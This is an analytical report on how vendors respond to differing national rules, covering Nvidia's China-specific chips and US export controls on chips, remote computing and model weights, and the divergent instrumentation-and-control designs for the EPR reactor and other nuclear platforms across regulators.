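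A month later President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a more powerful relative of the H100, to approved Chinese customers. BIS put this into a rule in Federal Register (2026), which replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case licence review for chips with a performance score below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, such as the H200 and AMD's MI325X. The MI325X has a score of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of about 6,000 GB/s, so BIS appears to have chosen limits that would include chips already on sale, whereas Nvidia had previously designed chips to comply with existing limits.

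The rule also leaves little room for regional versions. To qualify, a chip had to be on sale in the United States on the day BIS published the rule, which excludes any later chip made only for China. The vendor must certify that American customers will not have to wait for their orders, and that it will ship China no more than half as many chips as it has shipped for use in the United States. Once American buyers move to newer chips, the allowance will stop growing. Nvidia has already shipped the generation after Blackwell, so Chinese buyers would get the same H200 as Americans, but later.

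Each shipment must also leave from the United States, after an independent American laboratory has tested a sample. Because a Taiwanese company makes the chips, Nvidia had to import them first and pay a 25% tariff (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026).

The arrangement lasted less than a year. On 17 November 2026 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had stopped shipping these chips to China. It had sold $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter, about 2% of its reported revenue of $115.8 billion. Kress did not explain the decision or say whether it was permanent.

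Several explanations fit Nvidia's halt of H200 chip sales to China. Beijing had restricted imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology, and around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting its approval, according to AsiaOne. Washington had tightened its export rules the day before the halt. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's previous chief executive, had lobbied for the sales but resigned the week before. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that the company announced a new board committee on national security and export controls on the same day as the halt. Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, spoke of national security "making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

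Nvidia has withdrawn from the Chinese market, at least for now, but rules on both sides had already made it less valuable. The market was also only 2% of Nvidia's revenue, so leaving cost little. China's refusal to let most of the chips in probably mattered most, although Nvidia had made $2.4 billion in sales despite it.

### Compliance or evasion

CSET writes that Nvidia "legally developed chips below the control thresholds", and BIS did not accuse the company of breaking the earlier rules when it announced the 2023 ones. On this reading, a numerical limit defines what vendors may sell, and a chip just under it is legal. Huang also argued that the sales were good for the United States, and Technopolis News quotes him as calling the loss of the Chinese market "a disservice to our country".

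Patel and colleagues say in their title that the H20 and its relatives "circumvent" the restrictions. heise online's *Cat and mouse*, a German report on a later Blackwell chip, also describes Nvidia's redesigns as a way round a ban. American politicians and analysts who want to keep computing power from Chinese laboratories objected to the H200 sales as well, and Technopolis News calls that arrangement a loophole. BIS has also spoken of closing loopholes. In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, warned chipmakers that if they redesigned a chip around a particular limit so that China could still use it for AI, she would control the new chip the next day.

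The two sides mostly agree on the facts but disagree about whether a vendor should comply with the limit or with its purpose. One way to judge a redesign is by how much it hindered the training of the most advanced models, the main target of the 2022 and 2023 rules. By BIS's own assessment, the A800 and H800 did little to prevent such training, so the charge that they evaded the rules' purpose is fairly strong. The H20 had about 85% less processing performance than the H100, which is a serious handicap in training. It was strong at running finished models, which BIS's limits were not mainly aimed at.

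The charge is also weaker for later chips, because by then the government's own conduct had made the purpose of the rules hard for vendors to infer. It banned the H20, then allowed it in return for a share of the revenue, and then approved the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing performance.

Nvidia's record fits the theory better than the encryption case did. In the 1990s, many software makers gave Americans the export version with weak encryption, whereas Nvidia kept selling its full-strength chips at home. Its American customers would have noticed a slower chip at once, and limiting a finished design cost little compared with the sales at stake.

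### Renting instead of buying

A Chinese laboratory can use a full-strength Nvidia chip without importing it by renting computing time in a data centre abroad. The 2023 rules required a licence to sell controlled chips to any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going, including a subsidiary's data centre in another country. But CSET pointed out that Chinese companies could still rent computing time from cloud providers based elsewhere, including American ones. BIS asked the public for comments on this risk in October 2023, and the rental route stayed open for three more years.

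Renting chips abroad is regulatory arbitrage by location, carried out mostly by the customer. Vendors benefit because the cloud provider gains a tenant and Nvidia sells the provider an unrestricted chip. Renting may also have reduced demand for chips like the RTX 6000D, since a laboratory that can rent the full product abroad has less reason to buy a weakened one at home.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes this route. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a vendor needs a licence to ship advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go to a data centre that supplies significant computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another country under an American arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million in total processing performance, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's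 *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H200s, a low threshold for large users. AsiaOne reports that several Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in recent months.

BIS anticipated some redesigns this time. An operator cannot escape the threshold by spreading a customer's work over several buildings, because the rule counts data centres as one if they share work over a network. The provision treats buildings as the earlier rule on circuit boards treated chips, though Morrison Foerster does not make this comparison. The licence requirement also applies if a data centre starts serving Chinese companies after buying the chips.

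An exception covers commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people. A data centre could therefore need a licence to rent machines to a Chinese company for one purpose but not to rent it the same machines for another, so the operator has to know what its customers are doing with the chips.

The rule adds a separate licence requirement for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. American cloud providers will therefore find it easier than local ones to build data centres in those five countries, an advantage unrelated to the quality of their service.

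Data centres that were already supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or face export restrictions. They could instead drop those customers or keep the computing power they supply below the threshold. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computers that serve Chinese companies from the rest, which would create a regional version of the service. It also notes that BIS makes "contestable assertions" about whether some earlier rentals were legal, so operators who thought they were lawfully using a gap in the rules may face enforcement.

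It is too early to know what most operators will do. BIS is taking public comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster suggests that companies comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up linked data centres. Some operators may therefore wait to see whether either rule changes before they apply or drop customers.

### Software and model weights

Vendors have different choices under export controls on software than under controls on chips, because few software controls set a speed that vendors can keep their products below.

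In January 2020 BIS began requiring a licence to export certain AI software for analysing satellite and aerial images to any country except Canada. The rule covered software that trains a neural network to find objects such as vehicles or houses, but only if it had all four specified features. It had to let users mark examples of the object through a graphical interface, adjust those examples to a standard scale, colour and rotation, train the network on them, and find matching objects by their rotation. As with the first chip limits, a vendor could avoid the rule by removing one feature, for example by selling the full program at home and exporting a version without the interface. Such a change would be hard to detect from outside, since a vendor does not have to explain why an export version lacks a feature.

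Chip-design software, which engineers use to lay out the circuits of new chips, is mostly conventional, so it is relevant to AI mainly as an analogy. In late May 2025 the government wrote to the three main suppliers, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, to require licences for sales to China. Synopsys told its staff to stop selling there. The government lifted the requirement about five weeks later, in early July, and the companies began restoring access. None had time to develop a Chinese version, and a weaker product would not have helped, because the requirement depended on the customer's country, not what the software could do.

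The control on model weights never affected anyone. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), published in the last days of the Biden administration, required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It applied only to models whose weights were private, so a developer could have avoided the control by publishing them, which would have made them available to the people the rule was meant to keep them from.

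Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) explains that cloud providers would also have been expected to ask whether a customer training a model on their computers meant to export it, and to apply for a licence if necessary. Vendors had 120 days, until May 2025, to comply. That month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from the industry and allied governments. BIS formally removed the entry for model weights in November 2026, in the same document that restricted remote computing.

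Some companies restricted access to their finished models before any export rule required it. OpenAI began blocking use of its API from China in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies that are more than half owned by firms from countries it does not serve, including China, wherever those companies operate. Its ownership test resembles the one that BIS uses for chips. Both companies may have acted partly to stop rivals from copying their models or to stay on good terms with Washington.

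The November 2026 rule may turn part of that choice into a legal duty. It covers data centres that give Chinese companies "direct or indirect access" to large amounts of computing power, and BIS has said it is concerned about running advanced models as well as training them. A provider that answers enough queries from one Chinese company could arguably be supplying computing power indirectly. If BIS reads the rule that way, AI companies that serve Chinese customers from data centres abroad will need to measure how much computing each customer uses.

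## Regulators' reviews: one reactor design, several control systems

A chipmaker can design a product to fall just below a numerical export limit, but nuclear regulators judge whether a plant's whole control system is safe enough. Regulators in different countries can judge the same reactor differently, as happened with the EPR, a large pressurised water reactor from the French company AREVA. AREVA and its partners supplied it to Olkiluoto in Finland, Flamanville in France and Taishan in China, and AREVA and the French utility EDF also proposed it for Britain. The four countries' regulators reviewed its instrumentation and control system over the same few years and discussed their findings with one another. The system's software is conventional, so the case is only an analogy for AI.

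### Independence, common-cause failure and backup

A nuclear plant has control systems that run it from day to day and safety systems that act when something goes wrong, for instance by shutting down the reactor. Regulators require the safety systems to be independent of the control systems, so that a fault that disables the control systems does not also disable the safety systems needed to respond to it.

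Designers guard against random breakdowns by installing several copies of a safety system. The EPR has four, called divisions, so one can fail without stopping the others. Extra copies do not help against a common-cause failure, in which a single cause disables all of them. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Criteria for Diverse Actuation Systems for Nuclear Power Plants* (2018), the divisions of a digital system may all depend on the same software. Any programming mistake is then present in every division, and similar enough inputs will trigger it in all of them at once.

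The usual remedy is a diverse backup, a second system with a different design that can carry out the most important protective actions. It may use another kind of computer or none at all. The IAEA reports general agreement that such backups can work, but no consensus on how different they must be. Countries also disagree about how to classify an accident that coincides with a failure of the protection system. Some European regulators count it among the accidents that a plant's main safety systems must control, while countries that follow American practice treat it as a rarer event outside that category. This classification affects how strict the standards for the backup are.

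Digital systems make independence harder to prove. An engineer can work out what happens if a wire carrying one signal between two relays breaks, but a data link between computers carries many signals. National regulators compare their reviews of new reactors through the Multinational Design Evaluation Programme (MDEP). MDEP's *Common Positions on the EPR Instrumentation and Controls Design* (2020) explains that the designer of the EPR's control system had to show that neither broken hardware nor a subtle error in the content or timing of a message on these links could affect a safety function.

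Testing can supply some of the proof. Engineers state the reliability of a safety system as its probability of failure on demand. A probability of 10⁻⁴ means the system would fail to act, on average, once in every 10,000 times the plant needed it. A 2013 report by Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), *GDA Step 4 and Close-out for Control and Instrumentation Assessment*, describes a plan to run 50,000 tests on the EPR's protection system, including 46,500 statistical tests on a replica of one division. If the true failure probability were 10⁻⁴, the chance of passing 46,500 independent tests would be (1 − 10⁻⁴)⁴⁶⁵⁰⁰, or just under 1%. Passing them all would therefore support a claim of 10⁻⁴ with about 99% confidence.

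The same confidence in a figure of 10⁻⁵ would take ten times as many tests, and 10⁻⁹ would take about 4.6 billion. A designer who needs a figure that low has to combine two or more systems and argue that they fail independently, which testing each system separately cannot show.

### The British objection of April 2009

Britain's nuclear regulator was a directorate of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) until April 2011, when HSE made it an agency called the Office for Nuclear Regulation. It reviewed the EPR before anyone had started building one in Britain, so EDF and AREVA could choose which version to submit. According to HSE's *Step 3 Control and Instrumentation Assessment*, they chose the Flamanville design. The British control system therefore initially had the same architecture and technology as the French one.

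The design used two platforms, the general-purpose hardware and system software on which engineers program a plant's own functions. TELEPERM XS, developed for nuclear plants, ran the protection system that shuts down the reactor in an emergency. SPPA-T2000, an industrial product from Siemens, ran the normal controls, the main control-room screens and some protective functions intended as a backup. In a presentation on the Flamanville design, IRSN (2010), the institute that gave France's nuclear regulator technical support, pointed out that seven systems had to be independent of one another but had only two platforms to run on.

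On 16 April 2009 the British inspectors raised a regulatory issue, a formal warning that a problem could stop them from accepting the design. They explained why in a letter, HSE's *UK EPR Control and Instrumentation (C&I) Architecture* (2009). Regulators classify a plant's systems by importance to safety, with Class 1 the highest. In the EPR, lower-class systems could send signals into the Class 1 protection system, for example to permit or cancel a protective action. British practice normally allows data to flow only out of the protection system, so that faults in less rigorously engineered equipment cannot reach it.

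The control room also had no Class 1 displays or manual controls. Operators would apparently have had to use a Class 3 system to shut down the reactor by hand. The inspectors thought the companies had put most systems in too low a category, and agreed with the category of only two of the eight systems they listed.

The companies had claimed a failure probability of 10⁻⁵ for the protection system on TELEPERM XS and 10⁻⁴ for SPPA-T2000. Multiplying the two figures gave a combined claim of 10⁻⁹. The comparable claim at Sizewell B, an existing British plant, was 10⁻⁷ for the most frequent faults, and its second system used simple hardware instead of computers. International guidance normally allows claims no lower than 10⁻⁴ for a computer-based safety system. As far as HSE knew, SPPA-T2000 did not meet the nuclear standards for protection systems.

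Multiplying the figures is valid only if the two systems fail independently. If a shared fault had a one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) chance of disabling both, the probability of losing both would be at least a thousand times the claimed figure. The inspectors had grounds to suspect shared faults, because the same company had originally developed both platforms and many data links connected them. More modest claims would not have solved the problem, because the companies' own calculations showed that with more credible figures, the plant's estimated risk would approach or exceed HSE's limits.

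The letter suggested a hardware backup like the one in the Finnish design. Olkiluoto 3, the Finnish EPR, also had a Class 1 display system, as did a version of the reactor that AREVA had designed for the United States. HSE took this as a sign that such equipment was "reasonably practicable", British safety law's test of how much a company must do. A vendor that adds a safeguard for one country will therefore find it harder to refuse the same safeguard in Britain. Strict requirements can spread this way even when a second version is cheap, provided the regulators know what the vendor sells elsewhere.

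EDF and AREVA did not offer Britain the version with extra safeguards that AREVA had already designed for Finland, which is evidence against a policy of selling a single strict version. It doesn't clearly show that they wanted to avoid a regulatory burden, because EDF was building Flamanville in France for itself and had good reasons to want British plants to match it.

### The joint statement and the vendor's changes

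Other regulators had similar doubts. The Finnish regulator, STUK, had raised questions in December 2008, according to World Nuclear News' *Focus on EPR's systems* (2009). On 15 October 2009 the French regulator, ASN, told EDF that nobody had demonstrated the safety of SPPA-T2000 and asked the company to consider a different design.

On 2 November 2009 the three regulators published the *Joint Regulatory Position Statement on the EPR Pressurised Water Reactor* (ASN, 2009). They concluded that the original design "doesn't comply with the independence principle" because it had too many complex connections between the control and safety systems. The companies had agreed to change the architecture. The regulators expected the solutions to be similar in each country but not necessarily identical, because utilities and national rules differed. They gave backups for safety systems as an example of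 where solutions might differ, and said that every solution would reach an equivalent, high level of safety.

AREVA responded that nobody had questioned the actual safety of the EPR, World Nuclear News reported. That was fair, since the dispute was about proof, but a regulator that cannot confirm independence has no basis for assuming it. The problem was also harder to fix in Finland and France, which were already building their reactors, than in Britain, where the design existed only on paper.

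By then, EDF and AREVA had offered the British inspectors several changes. Networks would carry data only out of the protection system, and the companies would justify each exception individually. Operators would get Class 1 displays and manual controls. The companies would claim lower reliability for both computer platforms and add a backup without computers, the Non-Computerised Safety System. It would start some protective actions automatically when two of its four divisions agreed. From half an hour into an accident, operators could take further actions by hand, using controls wired directly to the switchgear that powers the plant's pumps and valves.

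The table shows the failure probabilities the companies claimed before and after the change. The last row is the product of the figures, assuming the systems fail independently.

| System | Original claim | Revised claim |
|---|---|---|
| Protection system on TELEPERM XS | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ |
| SPPA-T2000 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻² |
| Non-computerised backup | None | 10⁻³ |
| All of them together, if independent | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ |

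The total is the same, but each revised figure is easier to defend. No computer system now has to exceed the reliability treated as provable in the guidance. The backup runs no software, so a programming mistake cannot disable it. The combined figure still depends on the systems being independent of one another, so the regulator kept asking the companies to justify their claims for the systems in combination.

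HSE closed the regulatory issue in November 2010. It wrote in a letter quoted by Nuclear Engineering International that the companies had dealt with most of the key actions. They had not yet chosen the technology for the backup, and ONR's *Step 4 Control and Instrumentation Assessment* (2011) listed several matters they had to settle before construction, including proof that the backup differed from the computer systems.

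The inspectors found one weakness in the revised design too. The protection system, its computerised backup and the new non-computerised backup all used some of the same sensors, whose signals passed through the same processing equipment. Some modules in that equipment contained computers, and a fault in the equipment could have disabled systems that the companies described as diverse. EDF and AREVA proposed different signal-processing equipment, and in March 2013 ONR accepted their answers to its remaining questions about the control system. It left further checks for the detailed design of each plant.

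### The control systems each country ended up with

In its safety report for the British reactor, EDF places the backup in Class 2. The backup uses a platform called UNICORN, according to EDF's *I&C Tools, Development Process and Substantiation*, so this EPR has three platforms where the original design had two. The companies also moved some functions into higher classes. For example, the system for the main reactor controls rose from Class 3 to Class 2.

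France accepted a different solution. ASN (2010) reported that the regulator had asked EDF in July 2010 to duplicate some of SPPA-T2000's protective functions on TELEPERM XS, a change EDF had been considering since late 2009. EDF set up a new system to do this, which together with a minimum set of controls and indicators forms what EDF calls the "noyau dur", or hard core. Operators would use the hard core if SPPA-T2000 failed completely during certain accidents. ASN (2012) announced that this change had removed its reservations. EDF's safety report for the plant, *Rapport de sûreté de Flamanville 3* (2023), still lists the hard core among the plant's provisions for robustness.

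The French addition covers less than the British one. It protects the plant if SPPA-T2000 fails, but it runs on TELEPERM XS and would fail if that platform did. The British backup is there in case both platforms fail. The two countries also treat the equipment differently. In its *Avis relatif à l'architecture du contrôle commande du réacteur EPR Flamanville 3* (2011), ASN's expert group on reactors, the Groupe permanent d'experts pour les réacteurs nucléaires, saw no need to give the French hard core a safety class, although it wanted EDF to confirm this for the new system with further analysis. It also recommended that EDF write the hard core's maintenance and testing requirements into the plant's safety report so that the hard core would last.

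The networks also differ. In France, the computerised control room can send commands to the protection system if they go through a validation step that the expert group judged acceptable. In Britain, operators give such commands through Class 1 equipment, and one-way devices prevent lower-class networks from sending data to the protection system.

In April 2009, HSE described the hardware backup as already part of the design for Finland's Olkiluoto reactor, but World Nuclear News reported that November that the utility was expected to add one. World Nuclear News' *Stuk requests more details on EPR systems* reports that STUK reviewed the utility's plans and concluded that "no notable change" would probably be necessary, which suggests the backup was already planned. STUK still asked for clearer documents on how the systems that back each other up would stay independent.

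STUK did not approve the digital control system for Olkiluoto 3 until April 2014, and then approved only its overall architecture. The plant was about seven years late by then, partly because of checks on the control system's documentation (Dalton, 2014, *Finland Regulator Approves Design Of Olkiluoto-3 I&C System*). STUK still wanted more evidence that the digital systems and their backups were independent (World Nuclear News, *Regulator approves Olkiluoto I&C architecture*).

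| Country | Backup | Controls that can command the protection system | Regulator's acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | Separate hardware system | Class 1 displays and manual controls | April 2014, with more analysis to follow |
| France | Some SPPA-T2000 functions duplicated on TELEPERM XS | Computerised control room, with a validation step | April 2012 |
| UK | Separate non-computerised system, Class 2 | Class 1 displays and manual controls | November 2010, remaining issues March 2013 |

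China is missing from the table because the regulators' joint documents give no details of its design. MDEP reports only that every EPR has some type of backup and that the Chinese control system differs from the others.

### What the regulators agreed on

MDEP's 2020 paper CP-EPRWG-01 is the regulators' joint account of these reviews. The Chinese, Finnish, French, Swedish and British regulators supported it, and India's had no objection. The regulators write that "there was an impression of a standard EPR design" when the reviews began, and that they learned by comparing notes that there was no standard design.

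The regulators found that the designs differed mainly in their backups, their safety classes, the degree of trust in digital platforms, and how they handle conflicting commands. Several systems can send commands to the same pump or valve, and a priority module decides which command takes effect. The British design builds this module from relays and similar conventional parts and puts it in Class 1, because a wrong decision there could block the protection system.

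MDEP attributes the differences partly to regulators' expectations, such as different classification schemes and backup requirements, and partly to customers' preferences and the designer's choices. It does not say how much each contributed. The designer also varied between countries. AREVA and Siemens built Olkiluoto 3 for the Finnish utility at a fixed price, while in France EDF answered the regulator's questions and changed the architecture. Differences between the two plants could therefore be due to different engineering teams as easily as to different rules.

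The British record gives firmer evidence that at least some of the differences did not come from customer preference. EDF and AREVA submitted the French architecture, HSE objected, and the companies then added the backup, the one-way links and the Class 1 controls. The customer had asked for the design without these features. The revision history in EDF's *Class 1 Instrumentation and Control systems* records the additions in a March 2011 update to the safety report.

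The regulators found no significant design issue in TELEPERM XS, which plants use in the highest safety classes. They had reviewed the platform in varying depth, so their finding is weaker than several full, independent approvals. They also reported no significant issues in the EPR software written for the platform, although the British regulator had not yet been able to review the version for the British plant. French and British regulators initially doubted SPPA-T2000. The French experts later judged its controllers fit for the less critical protective functions, and Britain accepted the platform only with a much weaker reliability claim.

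AREVA thus sold every EPR with the same safety platform but not the same architecture. This is roughly what the theory predicts, given what a second version of each would have cost. TELEPERM XS had taken a large investment to develop and test, and AREVA had sold it for 11 types of reactor in 14 countries, according to *Flamanville 3*, a statement the company issued after the French approval. A special platform for one country would have been expensive and gained AREVA little, since no regulator had rejected the standard one. Medical AI vendors do something similar when they keep one model and vary its functions by country.

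The different backups also fit the theory's prediction that utilities would avoid paying for backup equipment their regulators did not require. EDF could have fitted a non-computerised backup at Flamanville, an option World Nuclear News mentioned in 2009. EDF instead chose to duplicate functions on a platform the plant already had, which was probably easier in a reactor already under construction.

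Neither the British nor the Finnish requirements became the worldwide standard. The companies came closest to reusing one design when they submitted the French architecture in Britain, but it was the lighter version, and the British regulator refused it. Four countries are a small sample, and not every difference between the plants is due to rules. For example, the version of SPPA-T2000 in the British proposal was becoming obsolete, so the companies planned to use another one.

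It is also uncertain which version of the control system is the strictest. MDEP's *Common Positions on the EPR Instrumentation and Controls Design* (2010), the first version of the regulators' paper, called backup systems an effective way to strengthen the EPR's defences. The paper's 2020 version adds the condition that backups must not make the control system or its maintenance too complex. Experience showed that common-cause faults in safety systems came mainly from mistakes in maintenance or calibration rather than from faulty design. Each additional system needs maintenance and calibration, so the regulators warn against assuming that a new backup always makes a plant safer.

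The French experts had faced the same trade-off in 2011. They concluded that the advantages of EDF's new system outweighed the complexity it added to the architecture. Their reasoning doesn't show whether the British backup, which adds a third platform, improves safety more. The backup's value depends on how likely both computer platforms are to fail together, which the companies and regulators had found hard to demonstrate. A vendor that wanted to sell the strictest EPR everywhere would have had no agreed way to tell which version that was.

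### Vendor choice or cooperation among regulators

The improvements shared by the EPR designs may have come more from cooperation among regulators than from any choice by the vendor. A group of regulators had been meeting about the EPR's control system since January 2008. HSE sent its April 2009 letter to ASN and planned to share it with the Finnish and American regulators, and that June the French expert group reviewed the control architectures of EPR projects abroad, as Groupe permanent d’experts pour les réacteurs nucléaires (2009) records. The companies then faced the same demand from three countries at once, so they could hardly have told one regulator that a change was impossible while making it for another.

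This objection is largely right about the architecture. In more than one country, EDF and AREVA proposed a design with weak separation between control and safety systems, and they changed it when regulators objected. Every country whose review is public ended up with stronger separation, but this is not evidence of a de facto Brussels Effect, because no vendor applied one country's rules in another country whose regulator had not asked for the improvement.

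Cooperation may not have been essential, however. STUK raised its questions four months before the British letter, HSE based its objections on its own safety principles, and IRSN traces its review of the French architecture back to November 2006. Regulators reviewing such similar designs would probably have found the same flaw without talking to one another. Working together probably gave their objections more weight, and it gave HSE the Finnish backup system as a precedent.

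Cooperation between regulators also had little to do with the use of a common platform. AREVA was already supplying TELEPERM XS to every EPR when the regulators began to compare their reviews, and they examined that choice and did not change it. The platform is therefore still good evidence of what a vendor does when it can sell one product in every market.

Cooperation did not lead the regulators to a common architecture either. In 2010 they listed support for standardising new reactor designs among their aims, and said they would coordinate decisions to help standardise the EPR's control system. The 2020 paper contains neither statement, and says instead that the regulators had communicated to identify the causes of the differences. By then Canada and the United States had suspended their reviews of the EPR and then left the group.

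The difference may be small, but MDEP counts the Chinese EPR control system as different from the French one, even though World Nuclear News predicted in 2009 that China's authorities would probably follow the French regulator, ASN.

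## Platform approvals: nuclear control equipment sold in several countries

AREVA sold every EPR with the same safety platform, TELEPERM XS, and other makers of control equipment also depend on reusing one platform in many reactor designs. The public records of other platforms show how much a vendor has to test, document or change when it submits a finished product to another regulator. These platforms run conventional software or fixed logic, so they are only an analogy for AI.

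### Two families of standards

Designers of nuclear control equipment mostly work to one of two families of standards. European regulators tend to use those of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). IEC 61226 sorts a plant's functions by importance to safety, with category A the highest. IEC 61513 covers the control system as a whole, IEC 60880 covers the software that performs category A functions, and IEC 60987 covers the hardware. American practice relies on standards from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). IEEE 603 sets criteria for safety systems of any technology, and IEEE 7-4.3.2 adds criteria for the computers in them.

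The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has written the 1991 edition of IEEE 603 into its regulations. The NRC's guidance on digital equipment endorses other standards and is voluntary, but Nuclear Plant Journal (2019) explains that it makes the NRC's reviews more predictable. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) judges a system against its own safety principles and treats the IEC standards as good practice.

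Both systems can accept products not designed for nuclear use. The United States uses commercial-grade dedication, in which a company gathers evidence that an ordinary industrial product is as dependable as one made under a nuclear quality programme. IEC 60880 has its own provisions for existing software. Evidence that satisfies one route does not always satisfy the other, as the cases below show.

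### One review for many plants

A vendor can have the NRC review a platform once instead of at every plant. The vendor submits a topical report describing the hardware, the system software and how engineers developed them, and NRC staff write a safety evaluation. A utility applying to install the platform can then cite the approved report, and the staff check only that the report fits the plant. The approval covers listed versions and leaves some questions, called plant-specific action items, for each plant to answer.

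The Tricon, an industrial controller that Schneider Electric now sells, went through this process early. It has three redundant channels, so two can outvote one that fails. In 1997 the Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for utilities, published a method for qualifying commercial controllers, and the NRC accepted it. The Tricon's maker then tested the controller with help from an outside laboratory, according to Invensys' *Triconex Topical Report*. It submitted the results in October 2000, and the NRC finished its review in December 2001, according to the NRC's *Review of Triconex Corporation Topical Reports* (2001).

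That approval did not cover every later version of the Tricon. Version 10 received its own safety evaluation in April 2012, more than ten years later, according to Control Global's *U.S. NRC Certifies Invensys' Triconex Controller Version 10* (2012). The public reviews of the Tricon are American, so the case shows the burden on a vendor of getting a new version approved, but not of entering another country.

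Other vendors have needed new evaluations when they changed the technology inside an approved product family. The Texas company HF Controls applied in April 2019 to add a version of its HFC-6000 platform based on field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits engineers configure for a task. The NRC approved it in March 2021, according to Holonich's *Final Safety Evaluation for HFC Topical Report RR9019-107-10, Amendment 4* (2021). Framatome's TXS Compact, a smaller FPGA-based relative of TELEPERM XS, went through its own NRC review, Nuclear Engineering International reports.

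### RadICS: from European to American rules

The Ukrainian company Radiy began making replacement parts for Ukrainian nuclear plants in the mid-1990s. In 2011 it designed its current platform, RadICS, which uses FPGAs instead of processors that run a program. According to the NRC's safety evaluation, printed in RPC Radiy's *RadICS Topical Report* (2019), Radiy designed and qualified the platform to European safety standards under a general industrial quality system, ISO 9001.

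Assessors had also examined RadICS for safety integrity level 3 (SIL 3) under IEC 61508, a standard for safety equipment in any industry. At that level, equipment that acts only when needed must fail less than once in 1,000 demands. The NRC did not evaluate the certification, because its rules do not use these levels. It judged the platform against IEEE 603 and IEEE 7-4.3.2 instead.

Most of the work for American approval appears to have gone into producing evidence rather than redesigning the platform. Radiy's subsidiary Radics set up a quality programme that followed NRC rules and dedicated the platform for American use. NRC staff spent four days in Toronto in April 2018 auditing development records at Kinectrics, a Canadian testing company. During the review, Radics also revised its descriptions of the platform's self-diagnosis, periodic testing and protection against common-cause failure,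 so the application contained more than its existing European documentation.

Radiy first told the NRC of its plans in January 2015, according to RPC Radiy's *Submittal of RadICS Digital I&C Platform Topical Report*. It applied in September 2016, and the NRC approved the platform in July 2019. The approval lists the permitted modules by part number. It omits a module for measuring neutron flux that appears in a photograph of the platform in the same evaluation.

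Adding to an approved platform was much quicker. In April 2020 Radics asked the NRC to accept three more input modules, two of them for temperature sensors, and the NRC approved them 67 days later. RPC Radics' *RadICS Topical Report* (2020) attributes the short review to Radics' use of the development process that the NRC had already accepted. The staff therefore examined only the dedication of the new parts and the results of new tests at Canadian laboratories. The 13 plant-specific action items from the first review still applied.

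The new modules also required changes to the logic of several approved ones, and those changes needed approval too. If Radiy improves a module for customers elsewhere, American plants cannot install the new version under the existing approval. A platform maker can therefore end up with different versions in different countries even if it wants only one, much as a medical AI vendor can when regulators review an update at different speeds.

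### Common Q: from American to British rules

Westinghouse's Common Q platform uses AC160 controllers from the engineering company ABB as its main computers. Shakun's *Common Qualified Platform Topical Report* (2021), now in its fifth revision, includes the NRC's evaluation of the platform. According to Westinghouse's *Common Q™ Platform*, more than 50 nuclear plants in Europe, the United States and Asia use it or will use it once they are built. Westinghouse chose Common Q for the protection system of its AP1000 reactor, which it also proposed for Britain.

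ONR set out its concerns about the protection system in its *Step 4 Control and Instrumentation Assessment of the Westinghouse AP1000® Reactor* (2011). It gave the reactor interim acceptance that year, with 51 issues to resolve before construction. Westinghouse paused the process and resumed it in 2014. In March 2017 ONR closed the issue covering the protection system's safety case (ONR, *GDA close-out for the AP1000 reactor*, 2017).

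Much of the work in between was documentation. Westinghouse wrote a new British safety case and compared the system with IEC 61513, IEC 60880 and IEC 60987 clause by clause. These documents fully covered only the clauses that say what a designer "shall" do. ONR also wanted answers on the "should" and "may" clauses, because of British law's "reasonably practicable" test. Complying with the same international standard can therefore take more work in one country than in another.

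Westinghouse reused some foreign evidence. In 2002, engineers finished assessing the AC160's existing software against IEC 60880 for Oskarshamn 1, a Swedish reactor. Westinghouse wrote an addendum to cover later upgrades and the platform's wider role in the AP1000. ONR still found gaps in ABB's records of how it had designed and tested the software, and Westinghouse agreed to recreate the missing documents.

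The American evidence for the AP1000's control-room screens was not enough for Britain. In the standard design, the screens run QNX, a commercial operating system. Westinghouse told ONR that QNX had not been developed under a safety-focused process and that its American dedication relied heavily on its record in use. The company had concluded that QNX did not meet IEC 60880 and said it would not use it in Britain. It identified two possible replacements, both with SIL 3 certificates, a kind of certificate the NRC had not considered for RadICS.

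This is a regional version, and the cause is fairly clear because Westinghouse attributed the change to the IEC standard. Using the replacement in every country would have produced a single, stricter version of the screens, but Westinghouse presented it only as a change for the British plant. Replacing software that the NRC had already accepted would probably have required another American review, with little to gain.

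Westinghouse kept VRTX, the operating system in the AC160 controllers themselves, although the case for it had a similar weakness. An ONR inspector who read the records at ABB's site near Gloucester found significant weaknesses in the evidence from past use. Westinghouse asked the supplier for source code and development records, and promised additional checks that would depend on what it received. Replacing VRTX would have affected the core of the platform, but the screens were easier to separate. The decision to keep VRTX fits the theory that vendors make separate versions where doing so is cheap.

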